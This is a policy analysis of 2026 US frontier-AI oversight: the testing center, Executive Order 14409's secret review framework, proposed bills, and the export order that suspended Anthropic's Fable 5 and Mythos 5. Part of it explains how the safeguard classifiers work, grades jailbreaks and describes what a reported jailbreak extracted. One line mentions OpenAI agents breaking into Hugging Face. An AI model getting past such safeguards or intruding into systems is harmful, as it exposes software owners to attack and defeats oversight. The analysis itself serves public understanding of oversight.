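The best argument for giving security officials a larger role is that they know how foreign intelligence services break into networks, so they can judge which of a model's skills would help those services most. But the May agreements already provided for classified testing and for experts from other agencies, so the center could use secret knowledge without security officials deciding what it published. A detailed public account of a successful attack could also help attackers, but a success rate with a margin of error would help them very little.

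Supporters of closer White House control also expect it to give the center more influence and perhaps more money. A finding that reaches the president's advisers directly is less likely to go unread in a department, and UK AISI gained similar access when one of its leaders also advised the Prime Minister. The center does need more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what UK AISI gets, although most of the leading AI companies are American. The new arrangement does not appear to have included a budget increase.

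The center is probably shorter of skilled people than of money for computing. A statistically adequate test on "The Last Ones" could use 4.7 billion tokens, which would cost about $21,000 at GPT-5.4 mini's output price of $4.50 per million. A frontier model might cost ten times as much, which would still be around 2 percent of the center's budget. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the AP that testers who check only an agent's final answer can miss serious mistakes along the way. Someone has to examine all the steps or build a reliable tool that does. Removing a director over his previous employer won't make it easier to recruit from the few companies where people learn this work.

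Critics of the new arrangement worry most about independence. The AP reports fears that officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the tech industry. Anthropic has reason to fear that officials could skew findings against it, since the White House is in a dispute with the company and would receive the center's results on its models. Nobody has shown that officials changed a result in either direction. But outsiders can't check this without published reports, and a company that gets a bad result can reasonably wonder whether politics influenced it.

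The public loses the kind of openness it has with car safety, where federal testers crash cars, publish the data and set standards, so a buyer can see how a car performed. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the AP that decisions about AI affect the public in the same kind of way and that officials should explain them openly. He thinks the choice of Clayton and Michael to lead the Force frames AI safety as a matter of national security and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

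Secrecy has a mixed effect on companies' willingness to share their models. A private report of a dangerous ability doesn't drive away customers, so some companies may prefer that findings stay private. But analysts told the Journal that the June order could disrupt release plans if companies feared that security officials would judge a model risky and delay it. That fear gives a company a reason to submit a weaker version for testing or to submit the model late. The center is less threatening because it can't delay a release.

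OpenAI has sided with the center. In a June policy blueprint, it called for the center to have more resources and responsibilities, and its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, praised the center's sophisticated testing and its relationships with leading companies. OpenAI has an obvious interest in supporting the center, since a civilian tester that can't block a release is about the mildest oversight the company could expect. But OpenAI is right about the center's experience. By June the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, while the new group had not yet started work.

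David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's first AI czar, objected to heavy testing, no matter who runs it, because it could slow deployment and hold back innovation. Clayton takes a similar view of speed. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Journal in an interview quoted in The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. Sacks now sits on the president's technology advisory council, presumably the body writing the Force's risk study.

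His objection is weak against the center as it stands, because its testing is voluntary and delays no one, though it would be strong against a rule that made every company wait for a small, underfunded office. Publishing a report after a model's release doesn't slow deployment, so the objection can't justify the center's silence.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants Congress to make the center a permanent part of NIST, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. A permanent office could still stop publishing, so a statute would also need to require reports. Congress could follow the law on weapons testing, which gives the defense committees the same report that the Secretary of Defense receives. It could require the center to send its committees every full assessment, classified where necessary, and to publish a summary within, say, 30 days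 of a model's release. Then, whether the director reported to Commerce or to the White House, an official who wanted to suppress a finding would have to break the law rather than make an informal request.

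## Executive Order 14409 and its classified threshold

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a classified federal capability threshold for AI models. The threshold concerns cyber ability, meaning how well a model can find and exploit flaws in computer systems. A model that meets it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks the developer for access before release, though the developer may refuse.

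### What Section 3 requires

The arrangement is in Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Three departments must act together:

- the Treasury
- the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), through the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American ones
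- the Department of Homeland Security, through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks

The departments had 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for working with developers. They must consult the White House Chief of Staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science and technology adviser, and the Commerce Secretary (through the director of NIST).

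The NSA Director makes the final decision on the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the Director of CISA and others from the Department of War. That list omits the Treasury, which has to help build the process, and Commerce, despite its testing center's experience.

The order is less clear about who designates a particular model. It directs the agencies to determine "the threshold at which an AI model should be designated", and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA Director. Read strictly, this covers the threshold but not individual models. Another clause lets developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model qualifies, but it names no official. Commentators, including Hickok (2026) in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, generally assume that the Director makes both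 decisions. Officials probably apply the order that way too. A company could cite the wording to dispute a designation, but it would gain little, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

Under the order, developers can take three voluntary actions. They can ask whether a model under development qualifies as a covered model, and they can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. They can also work with the government to select "trusted partners", organizations that receive the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

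Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to its trusted partners, who get it before the public does, though press accounts often describe the period as a review before public release. A company that wanted to give its partners three weeks with the model might therefore hand it to the government 51 days before the public launch.

Section 3 attaches no consequences to what officials learn in that time. If they find that a model can shut down a power grid, the order does not require anyone to add a safeguard, delay the release or tell Congress. The definition of a covered frontier model sets a capability threshold only in a limited sense, because the action it calls for is letting officials use the model, and even that is voluntary.

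Under the last clause of Section 3, nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This reassured companies less than it might have, because the clause limits only what agencies can do under Section 3, and the order elsewhere preserves any authority they have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls in a way that led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide.

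### What changed after the May draft

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May. He called off the signing because he did not want to impede the country's lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the draft, and very little of Section 3 changed before June.

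The main difference between the draft and the final order is the access period, which fell from 90 days to 30. The draft gave Commerce a small role by telling the agencies to consult the director of NIST, which is part of the department. The final order instead names the Commerce Secretary, acting through that director. The sentences on the NSA Director's determination and on licensing are the same in both versions.

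David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, had raised the industry's concerns with the president the night before the planned signing, Gizmodo reports, citing Politico. He argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary framework might become mandatory. On the other side, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had written to Trump asking him to sign the order and oversee frontier models more closely. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* treats the shorter period as a compromise between the two camps. An even earlier draft would have made the vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

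Thirty days is a reasonable length for testing, and longer than UK AISI allowed for its standard tests. But it leaves developers little time to fix what the testers find and resubmit the model, which 90 days would have allowed.

### One test result, from developer to designation

Suppose a developer suspects that its new model is good enough at hacking to qualify. The table follows the model through the order.

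| Step | What the order provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer comes forward | It may ask about a model under development | At what stage to ask, and how to know when to ask if the threshold is secret |
| Officials test the model | Treasury, the NSA and CISA maintain the testing process | Which agency runs the tests, how hard it tries, and by when |
| An official compares the result with the threshold | The NSA Director makes the determination after consulting others | Whether this covers each model, and how long it may take |
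| The developer learns the result | Officials share assessments "as appropriate" | Whether the developer gets a score, reasons or a chance to reply |
| The government uses the model | Up to 30 days' access before trusted partners get it | When the period starts, and whether a new version restarts it |
| The two sides choose trusted partners | They "collaborate" | The criteria, the number of partners, and who prevails |
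| The developer releases the model | It needs no license | What officials should do if they have found a serious danger |

The order provides for access to models that are already covered, but officials need some access to determine whether a model is covered. The framework presumably had to fill this gap in the second step. If officials spend two weeks testing the model and then take their full 30 days, the developer has to contact them 44 days before its partners get the model. If they rely on the developer's own scores instead, the designation depends on how well the developer elicited the model's capabilities.

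Weak elicitation could also keep a model out of the process. To use invented figures, suppose the classified threshold is solving half of a set of hacking tasks, and a company's model solves 35 percent of similar tasks with the company's usual scaffolding. A more skilled team might have got the same model to solve 70 percent. The company sees no reason to ask about a designation, so the more skilled team never tests the model. A mandatory test would catch this mistake, and if the threshold were published, the company would at least know how close it was.

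Under the order, the NSA Director decides the threshold after consulting other officials, who can object but cannot overrule the Director. The order has no rule for resolving disagreements among the three departments that design the framework together, but all three answer to the president, who can settle any dispute. This makes the American arrangement closer to a chain of command than the European one is, although it does not bind companies, which can withdraw at any step.

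### The framework of 31 July

A White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with selected companies at staff-level meetings. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would see the details. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement.

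The White House decided not to publish the framework. Outsiders know its contents mostly from people briefed on the meetings, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source system with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either of the last two terms. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review.

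This definition differs from the order's, which refers only to a threshold of cyber ability that a model either meets or doesn't. "State-of-the-art", like the European Union's "high impact capabilities", is relative to other models, so a model could stop qualifying once better ones appear, even if it remained just as useful to an attacker. The agencies may apply both tests, with the classified threshold deciding what counts as a national security risk, but nobody outside the process can tell whether they do.

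The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on security grounds. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a check before release matters more. But an open model would be difficult to limit to trusted partners for long, and many of the strongest come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA. The exclusion also suits American companies that favor open models. Nvidia's staff attended the meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and the Commerce Secretary the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios does not report that he asked for the exclusion.

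People familiar with the discussions told Axios that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This reduces the problem UK AISI had with Claude Mythos Preview, when a later version did better on the institute's tests than an earlier one. But it also means the government sees the model when the company is least willing to change it.

Companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. Semafor reported that some companies that were not briefed may also stay out because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. The companies that heard the framework would remain private also heard that officials planned a public event to promote it.

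It is also unclear whether a foreign government, including an American ally, can be a trusted partner. The EU and UK did not answer Axios' questions about this. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, even if only for the 30 days, UK AISI would lose part of the time it now has with a model before release.

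CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished by 10 September, and that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or say who had taken part. The public therefore learns of a review only if one of the parties chooses to disclose it. The article also reports that OpenAI disclosed it had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive".

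### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed Freedom of Information Act requests for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for it. The requests went to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

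Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) rests partly on the wording of Section 3 of the order, which classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, the 30-day period or the selection of partners. It also cites an unnamed White House official, who said that even if things were unclassified, the administration was not "going to broadcast them to everyone". It asks the court to order the agencies to hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September.

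The first records arrived in mid-September and ran to 132 pages, nearly all blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). They showed that Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides then reached an agreement in the case, but that the administration refused to produce the key documents on 30 October.

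The refusal was still informative, because the government had to list what it was withholding. The fullest account is in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a little-known news site that worked from the letter and index. The 30 records come to 60 pages:

- a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"
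- a seven-page draft executive order dated 24 May, which the government cites as the record on legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release

The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. This was around the time OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit new models to vetted partners. In the index, the government justifies withholding the names by saying that they come from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director's office. This is the first hint that companies propose customers and officials approve them.

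That reason for withholding the names is plausible, since a list of who holds an unreleased hacking tool would interest both competitors and thieves. The reasons for withholding the framework are weaker. One is an exemption for classified national security information, but the official quoted in August had implied that the document was unclassified, and companies had already seen it. It may repeat parts of the secret threshold, but officials could black those out. Another is an exemption for legal advice, presidential communications and internal deliberation, but deliberation normally means drafts and advice, and this document was final. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds, and no further disclosure appears to have followed by the end of November.

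Allen claims that the executive branch is now "choosing which companies can release their products", a power the order itself does not give it. The 28 messages, however, show that it has a say in which customers get some products first. Those first few weeks may be worth a lot to a company selling to banks and software firms.

### The dispute over secrecy

The best reason for secrecy is that it protects the tests. Hickok, who is critical of the order, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Secret tasks are also less likely to leak into training data, so a good score is better evidence of ability. And a developer that saw the tasks in advance could train its model to fail them to avoid designation.

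A column in Semafor argues instead that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start. Officials who see a model early can prepare defenses and consider how to use it against foreign networks, and they would keep such plans private anyway. The columnist adds that there is nothing to hide yet, because private companies know more about AI safety than the government does and nobody can certify a model as safe.

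The head start is a good reason to protect the model and the government's findings, but not to hide the rules. A foreign intelligence service gains nothing from knowing how a developer can contest a designation, and it can already read in the order that access lasts up to 30 days. The head start also creates a conflict inside the NSA, which both attacks foreign systems and helps defend American ones. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the agency's attackers may want to keep it secret while its defenders want it fixed. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models, but those are presumably in the unpublished framework.

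Critics object to the concentration of roles as much as to the secrecy. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA Director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. American weapons programs divide these roles among different officials. The international institutes' joint hacking tests showed that mistakes in AI tests are common enough to make this a serious objection. A faulty test environment in the classified benchmark could leave a dangerous model undesignated, and only the people who built the test would be able to notice.

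Developers also can't predict whether the order will cover them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that a developer should know before a training run ends whether the government will want to review the model. The largest companies can ask the government, so the uncertainty mainly affects smaller ones. Many of these will never build a covered model, but one that trained a small model specifically for hacking might not know it had crossed the threshold.

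Outsiders also have few ways to check what officials do. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. The Commerce Department's testing center might have filled part of the gap with its own reports, but in June the White House told it to stop publishing them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned that officials could use the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration, as Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic was in such a conflict at the time. Without published criteria, outsiders would struggle to distinguish retaliation from an honest security judgment, and officials would have trouble proving that their judgment was honest.

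These objections come from across the political spectrum. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right sent a letter asking for publication, Semafor also reported. Thierer would presumably prefer no review, while some of the letter's signatories probably want a stricter one.

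### A public screen and outside assessors

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government should review the strongest models before release. She proposes a public screen, followed by classified tests for the models that meet it. Export controls have worked like this for decades. The government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that required a license, so companies knew their obligations, but it kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, the screen could be an amount of training compute or a list of abilities.

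A public limit gives companies a reason to stop just below it. Nvidia did this in 2022, when it slowed the connections on one of its chips to comply with a new export rule. De Mooy recognizes this weakness in a screen based on compute and would add tests for dangerous abilities, checks for later changes to the model, and a power to update the criteria. Staying under the limit is less of a problem when the screen is based on abilities, because a model that really is worse at hacking is also less dangerous.

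She would also fill most of the gaps in the order's procedure. A review would have a maximum length, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. It would end in one of five ways:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a fixed delay while officials gather more evidence
- restriction under an identified law

The developer would get written reasons and could appeal to a different authority. Congress would receive unclassified summaries, and the public would get yearly figures on the number of models reviewed and the length and outcomes of the reviews. If the reviewing agency failed to report, it would have to notify Congress or an inspector general.

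Very little of this would help an adversary. If there were only one or two reviews in a year, readers might guess from the yearly figures which models had caused concern. But companies already announce some reviews, as OpenAI did, and customers would notice a public restriction on a popular model.

The appeal is the least developed part of the plan. An appeal body would need staff with security clearances who understood the tests well enough to disagree with the NSA, and it would have to decide within days to be useful before a launch. The other proposal for reforming the order could supply some of those staff.

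Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These are nonprofits that work mainly for the government, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory and a security engineering center run by MITRE. They already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Because their agreements restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in the federal program that approves cloud services.

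This would be a real improvement, but the centers are more independent of the companies than of the government. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would choose the centers and already pays them for other work. A center that told the NSA Director the benchmark was badly designed would be criticizing an important part of its main customer. Requiring the center to send its assessment to the congressional intelligence committees at the same time as to the Director would give it some protection, as a similar rule does for the Pentagon's weapons testers.

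Liu also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A water utility or the maintainer of a widely used program could then see whether it qualified. By De Mooy's count, roughly 100 organizations had access to restricted models in August without any published criteria. Publishing criteria is the easiest of the reforms because it would reveal neither the tests nor the partners' identities.

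### Bills that would change the arrangement

Sacks had warned in May that a voluntary review might become mandatory. The American AI Security Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would make review mandatory. Gottheimer announced it on 18 September, and the two introduced it on 10 November, according to MeriTalk. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, and the NSA would carry out the reviews.

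| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Voluntary | Mandatory for covered models |
| Abilities reviewed | Cyber | Cyber, and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| What officials receive | Access to the model | Access, and information on training, safety tests and release plans |
| Length | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
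| Changed models | No rule | New review after a substantial modification |
| Effect of the findings | None stated | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |
| If the government is late | No rule | The developer may release |

The bill settles several questions that the order leaves open. It ties the finding to an action, so a model's result would affect its release. It also covers biological weapons, which the order does not, although the NSA is a less obvious choice to assess those than to assess hacking.

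The right to release a model when the government misses its deadline sensibly protects companies from a slow agency, which could otherwise block a model without giving a reason. But it also means that a dangerous model could reach the market because the NSA was short of staff. Much would depend on when the review period began. If it began when a company first submitted a model, the company could answer questions slowly and wait for the deadline, but the NSA could delay as long as it liked if the period began only once it considered the submission complete. The European Union's rule on alerts from its scientific panel also allows this second kind of delay.

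Opponents of mandatory review mostly repeat Sacks's argument from May that delays would slow American companies and help Chinese ones. That argument is more plausible for the bill than for the order. A company that substantially changed its model every two months, and waited the full 60 days each time, would always have a version under review. Sixty days is also long enough for a foreign competitor to release a comparable model. Reviews would delay companies much less if most ended early, or if a modified model needed only the tests that its changes affected.

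A second objection is that a mandatory review would make the secrecy more harmful. A company can decline a voluntary review it doesn't understand, but under this bill it would have to follow the recommendations of an agency whose tests it may not be allowed to see. No test can prove that a model lacks an ability, so the NSA might reasonably want more time while the company reasonably asks how much testing is enough. This is a good argument for adding published criteria and an appeal to the bill, but a weaker one against requiring any review.

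New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes Gottheimer as saying that his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". At an event on 17 November, he said that outside testers could help developers but lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. That is true of most private evaluators but less so of the federally funded centers that Liu proposes, which could do part of the NSA's testing without new buildings or a new agency.

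Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would give the Commerce Department's testing center a permanent legal basis and authorize $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times the center's present budget. The center would evaluate models and write voluntary standards, and large developers would have to report serious safety incidents.

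The draft would also require audits of the leading companies twice a year. Labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it because it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports. Regular company audits are easier to plan than a review of every model, but they could miss a model that a company trained and released between audits.

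A third bill deals with models that are already running. A bipartisan group introduced it on 23 July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The government could instead restrict a system without shutting it down (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). This power would complement a review before release, since some dangers appear only in use. It would also need its own threshold, because "capable of catastrophic harm" could describe many useful systems.

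None of these bills appears to have become law by the end of November. The House had referred the American AI Security Act to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and Gottheimer was already talking about what lawmakers could do in the next Congress. Until Congress acts, the administration can revise or drop the framework without telling anyone outside the participating companies.

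## The export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order offering AI companies a voluntary review, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to let any foreign person use its two newest models. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

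Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations find and fix flaws in important software. Both models followed Claude Mythos Preview, which UK AISI had tested in the spring.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
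|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about a way round Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes the license requirement, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | Commerce allows more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

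### From Amazon to the Treasury

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells its models through its cloud service. In the week of the launch, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

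Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that officials later attributed the finding to a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon. At least five other companies also called senior officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, the president's former AI czar, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or pull the model, so the administration reluctantly issued the order.

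The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the 9 June launch and that officials had not objected.

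### Who tested the claim

In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private organizations spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic try to break Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says none of these testers found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. But the tests took place before Amazon's finding, so they could not confirm or refute it.

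It is much less clear whether any government evaluator checked the finding before the letter went out. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, but Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) does not date those tests or name the testers. It reports that CAISI and the NSA later judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, so both helped assess the repair, but this does not show that either examined Amazon's claim before the order.

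Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that administers export controls. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. He did not say that CAISI had tested the claim before 12 June. About a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter. A skilled team could probably reproduce one reported technique in that time, but would struggle to find out how much further the technique could go.

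According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarize, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, but apparently over a different matter. Officials had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told the officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Some news outlets named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

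*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also reports that officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. This suspicion would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which already ran with fewer safeguards and was not the subject of Amazon's report. If it was the officials' main concern, no test of Fable 5 could have resolved it.

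### Ability and safeguards

The order conflated whether the underlying model had a dangerous ability with whether Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using it. The argument was about the safeguards. Nobody seriously disputed the ability, and Anthropic itself says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

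Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor exchanges and block hacking requests that might be harmful. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably innocent. With this "safety margin", someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only harmless material. Anthropic describes three grades of jailbreak: a minor one stays within the margin or reaches ambiguous requests, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of such behaviors.

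Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic classed this as minor because other models did the same in its tests. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

That is good evidence that what Amazon obtained was not dangerous in itself, but weaker evidence about what a more determined user could have obtained with the same technique. A successful jailbreak, like any test result, shows only the minimum a user can obtain. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it had billions of dollars of business at stake in that conclusion.

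Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Sacks, however, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. The administration does not appear to have published a test that supports his claim.

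| | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Model lacks the dangerous ability** | Little danger | Users get what weaker models already offer |
| **Model has the dangerous ability** | The danger is contained for now | Users may reach the dangerous ability, depending on how far the failure goes |

A capability threshold places a model in one of the two rows, and a test of its safeguards places it in one of the columns. Neither result can replace the other. A test of the underlying model would give the same result for Mythos 5, which was for selected defenders, and Fable 5, which was for the public. A jailbreak report is also incomplete without a measure of the model's ability, because Amazon's result would have meant very little if it had come from an ordinary chatbot.

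One official told Axios that anything "at Mythos level or above" would have to go through the administration. That is a capability threshold, and Fable 5 was over it at release, before anybody had reported a jailbreak. If the threshold was instead the existence of any jailbreak, every frontier model had probably crossed it. Anthropic doubts that any developer can prevent all jailbreaks, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, agrees that nobody can currently meet such a standard. Officials seem to have chosen which company to restrict based on capability, then timed the restriction in response to the jailbreak.

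A rule that combined the two could work. It would require a model above a stated level of ability to have safeguards that withstand a stated amount of attack. The administration had not publicly set either threshold.

### What ended the suspension

The repair changed the model's safeguards but not its abilities. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. If it let through exactly 1 percent, and each try were independent, somebody who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting past it at least once. That overstates the danger, since repeated attempts can attract attention, and Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work.

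According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could still have rejected the first changes, as the official said, because strong safeguards can have a gap. Days before the order, the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so the public learned of CAISI's verdict from Anthropic.

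Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each one on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

Going by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, which connects the safeguard failure to the ability it exposes. Neither side's public argument made that connection very clearly in June. As with Meta's "uniquely" test, though, the criterion loosens over time, because a given jailbreak's score falls as other companies release more capable models. Governments would also have reason to want a say in a scale written by the companies whose products will be graded on it.

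### What a license requirement can compel

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, usually in private, that it now needs a license to export a particular item. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS can send these letters without a public comment period and has used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications, did not have to approve the letter, and that no interagency review had taken place.

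A license requirement forbids one kind of transaction without permission, but does not directly order a company to withdraw or repair a product. The letter warned of criminal and civil penalties. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered Anthropic employees who were not US citizens or permanent residents. Rozenshtein points out that this might have barred some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. As worded, the order also covered the British testers at UK AISI, so Anthropic would have needed a license before they could examine the repaired safeguards.

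American users could lawfully have kept their access, and lost it only because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time. The same letter would have done much less damage to a company that sold only to verified American businesses. According to Axios, Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick back that night after realizing that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

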